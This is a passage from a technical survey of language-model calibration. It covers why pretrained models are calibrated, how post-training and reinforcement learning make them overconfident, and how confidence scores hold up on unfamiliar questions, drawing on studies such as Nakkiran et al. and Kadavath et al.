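The argument at the start of this section holds only if the scoring rule applies to the correctness of answers. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities for whatever is being predicted, and language models are usually trained to predict the next token. Developers can remove this problem by applying a proper scoring rule directly to the model's stated confidence in its answers.

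The premise that training gets close enough to the optimum is easier to defend. Błasiok and colleagues showed that a model can be far from the global optimum and still be calibrated, as long as no simple adjustment to its outputs would reduce the loss much further. This condition plausibly holds for large networks trained on plenty of data. It fails if training stops early, or if a later stage of training optimizes for a different goal and moves the outputs away from the calibrated values.

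The artifact reading has its best case on whether calibration carries over to new questions. A proper score on the old data is compatible with an 80-point error on a different mix of the same questions, and it implies nothing about new kinds of questions. Defenders of the tracking reading have a strong reply, which is that a large network can represent far more than a flat 80%, and if separating types A and B lowers the loss, training should find the difference. Błasiok and colleagues cite a related result that minimizing squared loss over sufficiently deep networks yields multicalibration with respect to smaller networks. If real training comes close to this, calibration should survive every shift whose weights a small network could compute, provided that the questions and the model's accuracy on them don't change. That would cover many ordinary changes of topic and style.

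The evidence on whether real models achieve this automatically is mixed. Gollakota and colleagues tested rival models against the well-calibrated predictors and found almost nothing for the rivals to exploit. In a simulation by Ye and Li, however, random forests often had a lower overall error than a linear model but larger biases within demographic groups. The groups in that simulation were few and easy to define. With a language model, there are many more possible groups, and the rarest ones contribute least to the loss.

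Even perfect multicalibration would fall short of tracking, because tracking requires confidence to change when reliability changes on the same question. Training still gives some advantage to confidence based on an internal signal, because reliability also varies during training. The same question may appear with and without a helpful document, and the model's knowledge grows from one update to the next. Confidence based only on the question's surface features would keep going out of date, while confidence based on how readily the model produces the answer would adjust by itself. This advantage is smaller than it appears, since a model could also learn that documents help and refit its confidence to its current accuracy at each stage, although that refitting stops when training ends. If the two kinds of model give the same confidences on all the training data, they get the same score, so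 which one emerges depends on which mechanism the network learns more easily.

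## Why pretrained language models are calibrated without being trained for it

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token, and that loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. Yet models with only this training are well calibrated on many kinds of question. The leading explanation also suggests why later training often damages this calibration.

### Measuring confidence in a meaning

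Pretraining applies the cross-entropy loss to a model's next-token predictions over an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, so a base model should be calibrated about tokens. That amounts to being calibrated about answers on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but not on an open question, because many different strings of tokens express the same answer.

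*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 Apple study by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, measures calibration by grouping answers by meaning. The researchers show the model five worked examples, ask a question, and sample 50 answers using the model's own probabilities. Software then groups the answers that mean the same thing, with help from a second language model where the wording varies. The largest group's share of the 50 answers is the model's confidence, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is correct.

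Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 50 times. It answers "Canberra" 20 times, "It's Canberra" 9 times and with a full sentence naming Canberra 6 times. It names Sydney 12 times and Melbourne 3 times. The largest group, Canberra, has 35 answers, so the confidence is 35/50 = 70% (with a standard error of about 6.5 points), and the model is right. The experimenters calculate this confidence by counting answers, and the model never states it.

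### From a lower loss to calibrated answers

Now suppose the model is overconfident, and its favorite answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could then lower its next-token loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of its favorite answer by 6/7, which brings the total down to 60%, and the probability of everything else by 4/3. The average loss per question would change by

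−0.6 × ln(6/7) − 0.4 × ln(4/3) ≈ −0.023

A model that is miscalibrated about meanings therefore has avoidable loss on tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, which extends the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues from yes-or-no outcomes to whole texts.

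The next step is to assume, as Błasiok and colleagues do, that training finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible but still unproved for real training.

It remains to say when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't rescale finished answers. It has to build the correction into each token as it goes. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability of a token is proportional to

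old probability × (1 − (1 − k) × g)

Here g is the chance that the answer ends up in the favorite group if the model writes that token. The number k sets the strength of the correction, and going from 70% to 60% requires k = 9/14, or about 0.64. If the first token is "Canberra", g is 1 and the multiplier is 0.64. If it is "Sydney", g is 0 and the multiplier is 1. "The" leaves the answer open, so g is still 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1, "Canberra" has 6/7 of its original probability, as required, "Sydney" has 4/3 of its original probability, and "The" is unchanged.

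To make this correction, the model needs to estimate, before it writes a word, how likely it is to end up giving its most likely answer, which determines k, and how each possible first token would change that probability. In this sense, it must already represent how its own answers will be distributed. A theorem shows that if the network has this information, a small extra circuit can compute the correction, but it is only a conjecture that training would easily learn it.

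The condition can be checked without knowing any correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues added small sets of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, to base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to predict, directly from a grade-school math question, the spread of final answers the original model would give. Where the adapter learned this well, the original model was also well calibrated. Calibration errors were large where the adapters did badly, which happened when the model worked through the problem before answering and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

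### Three predictions

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer immediately. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on another objective, or when the model reasons step by step before answering and so can't predict its answer in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition math), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or in a sentence. Calibration error didn't depend on how accurate the model was, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones.

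The table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of ECE. Cells with two numbers show the errors for one-word and one-sentence answers.

| Model and style of answer | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, immediate | 0.017, 0.018 | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.024, 0.030 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
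| Instruction-tuned, immediate | 0.490, 0.941 | 0.507, 0.947 | 0.504, 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 means that the model gave the same answer almost all 50 times and was almost always wrong. The prompts for immediate answers don't allow any working, which makes competition math much harder. But the base models were given the same restriction, and their answers varied about as much as their accuracy warranted.

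Comparing versions of the same model helps isolate the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (more next-token training, on example answers), and one that had also been through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI had reported a similar drop in calibration for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

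Unexpectedly, the base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step. On a grade-school math problem, for example, 30 of 50 chains of reasoning might reach the right number while the other 20 reach various wrong ones. When the answers split this way, the most common one is almost always right, but the model's confidence in it, measured as its share of the chains, is only 60%. In theory the model could do better by shifting probability toward the answer that most of its chains reach. But as Nakkiran and colleagues point out, it can't predict that answer before it has finished reasoning.

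### What rewarding correct answers does

Reinforcement learning on correctness is now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose there are 100 questions that the model can't tell apart in any useful way. Its favorite answer is right on 70 of them and its second choice on the other 30. The pretraining loss, being proper, is lowest if the model gives its favorite 70% of the time. But with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives its favorite a fraction s of the time has an expected reward of

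0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

which is highest at s = 1. The model earns most by always giving its favorite, and its 50 samples will then agree completely on answers that are right 70% of the time. Wagner and Abend trace this to the fact that a reward applies to a single output, whereas a proper loss applies to a whole distribution. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This weakens the pull toward certainty, but many recent training runs leave it out.

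Total confidence does no harm on problems the model has learned to solve. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes overconfidence on other problems to the fact that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, while correctness can change abruptly. A model that is certain about one problem will therefore be nearly certain about a similar one, even when it gets that one wrong.

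Ma and colleagues also measured this effect by training Qwen3-8B on math problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. The model's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its average ECE over five math benchmarks still fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The model also became slightly worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce calibration error while making a model more confident in its wrong answers.

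Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found much the same on commonsense multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B started with an ECE of 16.8 points. GRPO lowered it only to 14.8, and they attribute even that mainly to higher accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct option lowered it to 6.0, as expected, because it applies a proper scoring rule directly to the answer. They also examined why GRPO helped so little. The model's reasoning determines its choice before it names one, so the probability of the final token is close to 1 whether or not the choice is right. Reinforcement learning can only favor behavior that the model sometimes shows, and the model made almost no well-calibrated attempts. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, with identical training data, supervised fine-tuning gave a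 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

All these models had already been through post-training, so the results miss any damage it had already done to calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones. The tuned models also gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. The chat format caused part of this increase, but three tuned models tested without it still made these confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as the base models.

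Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of this. Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning already narrows a model's range of likely answers, and that preference training then makes the top answer more probable relative to the rest. This is consistent with the theory, because a proper loss makes a model calibrated only for the kind of text it trains on. Example answers mostly come from writers who know the answer, and a model that imitates them may learn to sound equally certain, even on questions it can't answer reliably.

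A proper scoring rule can fail if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this problem in GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. For example, a model might try forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 for an event with a 70% chance of happening. Under the Brier score, 0.9 scores better by 0.08 if the event happens, and 0.7 scores better by 0.32 if it doesn't, so 0.7 is better on average by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04. GRPO's division makes the two gaps the same size, so 0.9 gets the higher average reward because it scores better more often. On synthetic data, GRPO produced an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division, at the same accuracy.

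### Does reasoning make calibration worse?

Base models do seem to be calibrated, at least in math. The evidence on tuned models is more mixed and depends on how one measures confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found that reasoning usually made their token probabilities less calibrated. In one case, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when the paper measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons.

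That seems to conflict with the third prediction of Nakkiran and colleagues, who also measure agreement. But their results show the same improvement in tuned models. In the table above, step-by-step reasoning cuts the error from at least 0.49 to at most 0.154. Reasoning can worsen a base model's calibration because the model is already well calibrated when it answers immediately. A tuned model starts out poorly calibrated, and reasoning probably helps by making more of its answers right and its wrong answers more varied. The token probabilities don't benefit, because each chain of reasoning ends with a confident statement of its conclusion, whatever that is.

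More reasoning can make calibration worse. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning could raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy on problems designed to mislead them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that on questions from prediction markets, the probabilities stated by GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting were less well calibrated than those of simpler models.

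Confidence also means something different before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, it estimates whether the model can solve the question, and afterward, whether this particular answer is right (*CALIBER*, 2026). Reinforcement learning can affect the two in opposite ways. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained by different methods, on four math benchmarks. The original model's confidence before reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.594. After reinforcement learning this fell to 0.320, well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail.

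After reasoning, however, the same model's confidence was the most useful of all. Voting among only the most confident 10% of its attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while doing the same with the supervised model lowered accuracy by about five points. Li and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities were concentrated on a few next tokens. Before reasoning, this measure may reflect how the model tends to begin an answer more than its chances of success.

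### Knowing what one would say and knowing whether it is true

The results on base models give some support to the tracking reading. The mechanism works only if the network has a usable estimate of its own answers before it gives them, and that estimate is information about the model itself. The adapter experiment suggests that the network has this information when calibration is good. It doesn't show that the information is privileged, because the experiment included no outside predictor for comparison. Another model trained on the same 50 answers per question might have predicted them just as well.

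More importantly, the estimate concerns what the model would say, which may be false. Suppose that 48 of 50 samples repeat a popular misconception. A model that predicted this perfectly would be 96% confident in a false answer. Nakkiran and colleagues expect such failures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the pretraining data in the way their theory requires. The model's fit to the text it learned from is the link between "the model would say this 70% of the time" and "this is right 70% of the time", so this part of the explanation supports the artifact reading.

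A base model can be calibrated on both trivia and math even if its accuracy differs greatly between them, so it isn't just applying an overall success rate. In theory, this requires only that the model can tell the kinds of question apart and predict its own answers. But a model with a general skill at judging difficulty might be equally well calibrated.

The two readings differ when training changes what a model would say. If developers teach it a true fact, its answers will converge on that fact, and its confidence and accuracy will both rise. A falsehood taught the same way should make its answers converge just as firmly, so its confidence will rise even though its accuracy falls. Confidence measured by agreement therefore reflects how settled an answer is, and it is a good guide to reliability only when the training text supports true answers.

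Ordinary post-training can also make a model give the same wrong answer consistently. When Huang and colleagues resampled the tuned models' confident errors, 68.4% recurred as the same false answer. A measure based on agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51 in the tuned models, about the same as guessing.

Calibration could still have been a disposition even though it is so easy to lose, since objects can lose dispositions, as a fragile glass does when heat treatment makes it tough. But post-training changed the models' answers, and their confidence did not adjust to how often the new answers were right. This counts against the view that confidence tracks accuracy, at least when confidence is measured by agreement or by the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

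The models may still have better information than these measures show. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models overrate answers presented as their own. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), they are significantly less confident in the same answer when it comes from the user. Who gives an answer doesn't affect whether it is true, so at least some of the overconfidence must come from the conversational role that post-training teaches. That part would be a mask in the sense described earlier, possibly over a sounder judgment.

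## Confidence scores tested on unfamiliar data

If post-training masks a sounder judgment, researchers can try to measure it without relying on the model's self-reports. Some methods use a number taken from the model, such as its token probabilities, while others train an extra component to predict whether an answer is right. Whether calibration is a stable disposition or a fitted artifact, these scores should do well on questions like the ones researchers fitted them to, so the informative tests use different kinds of questions.

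### What a shift test can show

In a shift test, the experimenter fits a confidence score on one set of questions and applies it, unchanged, to a different set. The model's accuracy has to differ between the two sets, because otherwise even a score that gave every question the same confidence could stay calibrated.

Suppose a confidence score is perfectly calibrated on trivia, with 100 answers each at 90%, 60% and 30%. The table shows how it might do on a harder subject. In the case where both the ranking and the percentages stay accurate, the harder subject has more low-confidence answers (50 at 90%, 100 at 60% and 150 at 30%). The other cases keep 100 answers at each level.

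| Questions | Right at 90% | Right at 60% | Right at 30% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0 | 0.78 |
| New subject, ranking and numbers survive | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0 | 0.73 |
| New subject, only the ranking survives | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| New subject, neither survives | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.27 | 0.50 |

If a confidence score fitted on trivia still ranks answers in a new subject by how likely they are to be correct, but its values no longer match the model's accuracy, the score tracks something relevant to both subjects and only its values are specific to trivia. This result favors the view that the values are a fitted artifact. It doesn't settle where the ranking comes from, since a general skill at judging difficulty would also produce it.

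If both hold on the new subject, the score may track reliability, but the model may instead be good at judging difficulty, or the training set may have been so varied that the subject wasn't really new. The result fits all three explanations equally well. If both fail, either the score was an artifact or it tracks reliability only over a range that excludes the new subject.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.27 whether or not higher confidence still means an answer is more likely to be correct. If it does, correcting three numbers would repair the score, but otherwise the score is useless. Readers can't distinguish these cases when a study reports only ECE.

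### Distorted images and scrambled advertisements

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large test of this kind. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on distorted copies, using 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. A blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog, so they could compare confidence with accuracy at every strength.

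One method tested was temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfident networks. It divides a network's raw score for each label by a single number, chosen using held-out clean images, and then converts the results into probabilities. With two labels, a gap of 4 between the raw scores gives a confidence of 98%. Dividing by 2 shrinks the gap to 2 and the confidence to 88%. The divisor then stays fixed, so a blurred image gets lower confidence only if the blur itself narrows the gap.

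Another method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. If six networks assign 95% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", and the other four assign the reverse, the average for "cat" is 59%. An ensemble therefore becomes less confident when its members' predictions differ, and this doesn't require labels for the distorted images.

The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across all the shifted versions of each dataset. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, ImageNet has pictures in a thousand classes, and Criteo has records of clicks on online ads. For Criteo, Ovadia and colleagues created the shift by randomly replacing some of the features.

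| Dataset | Untreated network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild distortions, but its calibration error grew quickly as distortion increased. On the Criteo advertising data, it was worse than no treatment. This clearly fits the view of calibration as a statistical artifact, because the method fits one number to one level of accuracy. Ensembles stayed much better calibrated on distorted images, while a single network with twice as many filters did not, so size alone can't explain the benefit. Disagreement between networks seems to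 track reliability over some range of image distortions, though ensembling did not improve expected calibration error on Criteo.

Some of their tests included inputs for which none of the available answers was right. They trained text classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and then gave them posts on ten other topics, where a good classifier should spread its probability widely. Only ensembles were consistently less certain about the new topics. They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on those ten classes and sixty unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

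Later work has reduced these errors without removing them. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that networks are best calibrated early in training, and that further training raises their confidence much more than their accuracy. They save an early version of the network and penalize the final version when its predictions depart from the early ones. On distorted CIFAR images, this gave a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion.

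They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, on the easier of two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Easy), and tested it on three other sets.

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | ECE | With the early anchor: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (used for fine-tuning) | 92.8% | 6.5 points | 92.7% | 1.7 points |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 6.7 | 92.2% | 2.5 |
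| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 18.3 | 77.6% | 9.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4 | 73.1% | 12.5 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, calibration error hardly changed on SciQ, where accuracy stayed the same, and grew on the two datasets where accuracy fell. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus this error. By this estimate, the ordinary model's confidence was about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% on CommonsenseQA, a drop of 2 points while accuracy fell by 21. The anchored model's confidence fell by about 9 points while its accuracy fell by 20, a little under half the drop needed to match the fall in accuracy.

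### A trained score for "I know"

In the founding study for language models, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. They put each question from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to the model 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. Because they trained with cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, the best prediction for that question was 20/30, or 67%. They added an extra output to the model for this prediction and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. They read the prediction at the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer.

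The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was very well calibrated on trivia questions held out from training. Kadavath and colleagues then tested its confidence score on arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage), writing Python functions, and GSM8K (math word problems). For comparison, they trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

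| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained confidence score did not transfer fully to any of the four datasets. On arithmetic, it ranked questions even better than it did on trivia but was badly calibrated. On LAMBADA, both ranking and calibration were mostly poor. The score was low for nearly every passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. Results on Python and GSM8K fall in between, but their Brier scores overstate how well the confidence score worked. A confidence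 score that is low for everything does well when most answers are wrong, and the model failed most GSM8K problems and probably many of the programming ones. Kadavath and colleagues give this warning about GSM8K.

On new tasks, the model's confidence scores were usually too low, possibly because it treated an unfamiliar format as a sign that it didn't know the answer. The ranking of questions by confidence carried over better in larger models. However, the prompts for arithmetic and LAMBADA began with ten solved examples, so the model did not have to recognize the task from a single question. Even with these examples, its confidence scores on LAMBADA were badly miscalibrated.

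Kadavath and colleagues also tried temperature scaling on versions of their models trained with human feedback to act as assistants. The probabilities these models gave to answer options were badly overconfident, but dividing the raw scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. No single divisor could do this for the distorted images. If post-training exaggerates confidence by about the same factor everywhere, it hides the model's calibration without destroying it. Kadavath and colleagues caution that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no single divisor can repair.

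### Documents, hints and "none of the above"

The study's strongest evidence for tracking comes from experiments that kept the question the same but changed the information given to the model. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average score, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The training for P(IK) had included no such articles.

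The researchers did the same with hints for GSM8K problems. The score generally rose as they showed the model more of a worked solution, most consistently for the version trained on four tasks. Misleading hints, made from the model's own reasoning in failed attempts, partly fooled the model but produced lower scores than good hints. Hints taken from a different problem lowered the score.

A lookup table of past accuracy by topic can't explain this, because it would have given the rodeo question 18% both times. The results with irrelevant hints also rule out the simple rule that any extra text makes a correct answer more likely. But a worked solution makes a problem easier for anyone, so a general skill at judging difficulty would produce much the same change in scores. The results with misleading hints suggest that the score partly reflects how relevant and plausible a hint looks, rather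 than whether it leads to the right answer.

These comparisons show that confidence rose, as it should, when the model was given help. Full tracking also requires confidence to rise by as much as accuracy does. If the article raised the model's accuracy on questions like the rodeo one from 18% to 95%, a confidence score of 78% would reflect only about three quarters of that gain.

Even so, this is better evidence than a low average error, which a score can have even when it is useless for judging individual answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) has an example from a small Llama model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The paper's proposed method had a lower ECE than P(True), 0.068 compared with 0.089, but its AUROC was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing, while P(True)'s was 0.818. The model was right 54.6%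 of the time, and giving that figure as the confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.248, a little better than the method's 0.260.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that ECE, Brier score and AUROC don't account for how much natural language varies. A confidence score could do well on all three and still change sharply when the question is rephrased. A score that tracks reliability would change when the model is given a helpful document, but not when the question is only reworded.

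In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues examined the probabilities that models gave to lettered options. Their largest model was well calibrated on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in its usual form. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. The model chose it too rarely, and including twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

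Choosing among concrete answers only requires judging which is most plausible, whereas "none of the above" requires judging whether any of them is good enough. Good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions could therefore come from comparing options, without any sense of whether the model knows the answer. However, the model was well calibrated over most of the range when the researchers showed it one proposed answer and asked whether it was true. It could apparently judge an answer without comparing it to others, so the phrase "none of the above" may have been part of the problem.

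### Calibrators for reasoning models

Recent methods must handle reasoning models, which are often overconfident, and new tasks for which correct answers may be unavailable. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) calibrate without correct answers by asking the model each question twice and recording only whether the two answers match. If the model gives a particular answer 70% of the time, a second attempt has a 70% chance of matching it. A single match or mismatch is a noisy measure of that probability, but the noise averages out over many questions. A calibrator can therefore learn to predict agreement from two attempts per question, and it needs only one attempt once it is in use.

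The remaining error has two possible sources. If C is the reported confidence, S the rate of agreement and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then at each level of confidence

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

Suppose the calibrator reports 80% confidence for answers that the model repeats 75% of the time and that are right 60% of the time. Of the 20-point gap, 5 points come from mispredicting how often the model repeats its answer, and 15 come from the difference between how often it repeats the answer and how often the answer is right. Zollo and colleagues prove that the first error shrinks toward zero with enough data, but the proof assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as that data. Their method does not limit the second error.

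The paper tested nine models on two math datasets and six of them on three sets of general questions, then tested each calibrator on a dataset not used to fit it. It also fitted calibrators on math problems in some languages and tested them on problems in others, for example by separating Romance from non-Romance languages. The table gives the average ECE. "Recalibrated" means that the token probabilities were adjusted to match agreement. The trained predictor takes the model's internal state as input.

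| Score | Math, same dataset | Math, new dataset | General questions, same dataset | General questions, new dataset | Math, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Recalibrated token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Trained predictor of agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 fresh answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

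Zollo and colleagues found that recalibrating the token probabilities more than halved the error on the original math dataset but increased it on a new one. Ovadia and colleagues had found the same with temperature scaling on advertising data. The trained predictor did better under every kind of shift, although its error on math roughly doubled.

Agreement among fresh answers barely changed, since it involves no fitting. It measures the model's behavior on each question, so it would reflect any change in that behavior. But it requires 100 attempts per question, and a model may still repeat the same wrong answer.

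Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Pinocchio* that this weakness is severe on hard questions. They measured how much an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to the same question varied in meaning. On trivia, this predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.740. On 700 hard questions, of which the model got 21% right, the AUROC was 0.476, and drawing 40 answers instead of 10 made no difference. The model's average token probability did worse, at 0.413.

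Hayes and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The model often follows the same wrong reasoning every time, and the software that groups answers by meaning was built for short sentences and handles long solutions poorly. Only the repeated errors are evidence against the model's own confidence, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure they explain.

One method uses a separate model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. It was trained on 32,419 graded answers from seven models on 20 benchmarks. Its AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.86 on new questions answered by the same seven models and averaged 0.81 for thirteen models absent from its training data. Its calibration transferred less well. For four of the new models, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged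 from 0.21 to 0.30, compared with 0.11 on the original test set. Refitting the estimates with 100 graded answers per model reduced the error to between 0.05 and 0.08.

These results show that confidence scores that still rank answers well on unfamiliar data are weak evidence of self-knowledge. The calibrator ranks models' answers well without access to the models themselves. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones when several models had answered the same question, with an AUROC of 0.726, so it isn't relying only on question difficulty and must be using signs of error in the text itself.

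### How unfamiliar the questions were

A confidence score can be tested on questions unlike those it was trained on, even when the model has already been trained on similar material. Kadavath and colleagues' models were pretrained on 850 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of it code, before any score was trained on trivia. The Python tests therefore measured whether a score fitted to one kind of knowledge applies to another kind that the model also has. They give little information about subjects absent from the model's training data. The distorted images are a better test of that, because they were new to the networks themselves. Later studies that use TriviaQA and GSM8K have a further problem, since both have been public for years and current models may have been trained on some of the questions and answers.

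It is also unclear what the score learns from broader training. AUROC on LAMBADA rose from 0.606 to 0.853, but the broader training included LAMBADA, so this shows only that the score can learn the task. The rise on GSM8K, from 0.624 to 0.752, is more informative because neither version was trained on it. But the broader training included arithmetic, which word problems require, so the gain may come from training on a related subject. Calibration error on GSM8K also shrank, but it went from mostly underconfidence to mostly overconfidence. If the score had learned to track the model's reliability, it should have become more accurate without overshooting.

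Hayes and colleagues' results also suggest that the scores depend on what the training data covers. When they removed five benchmarks at a time from the training data, the AUROC was 0.875 on those benchmarks and 0.877 on the ones they kept. But each time they removed one or two sets of math problems with pictures, at least one similar set stayed in, so the small gap may not reflect a general ability.

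When they removed whole domains instead, the ECE was 0.271. Refitting the scores on about 100 graded answers from the missing domain reduced it to 0.050 but could not restore the ranking, which had also become worse. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets within a domain, but not consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to math.

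An experimenter could separate coverage from general ability by keeping the number of training questions fixed, spreading them over more subjects, and testing the score on subjects increasingly unlike any of them. If broader training only widens coverage, the gains should shrink as the test subjects become less familiar. Existing comparisons rarely control for the number of training examples. Hayes and colleagues found that training on answers from several models worked much better than training on answers from one, but they note that the larger mixture also contained more examples, so it is unclear whether the variety or the extra examples helped.

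## Training models to state how sure they are

Researchers took the confidence scores in those tests from a model's probabilities, its repeated answers or an added component. Developers can also train a model to write its confidence beside its answer. Researchers who study this training choose the labels the model learns from. If the trained model's confidence differs between cases that had the same label, it can't have learned that difference from the labels.

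### From averages to graded answers

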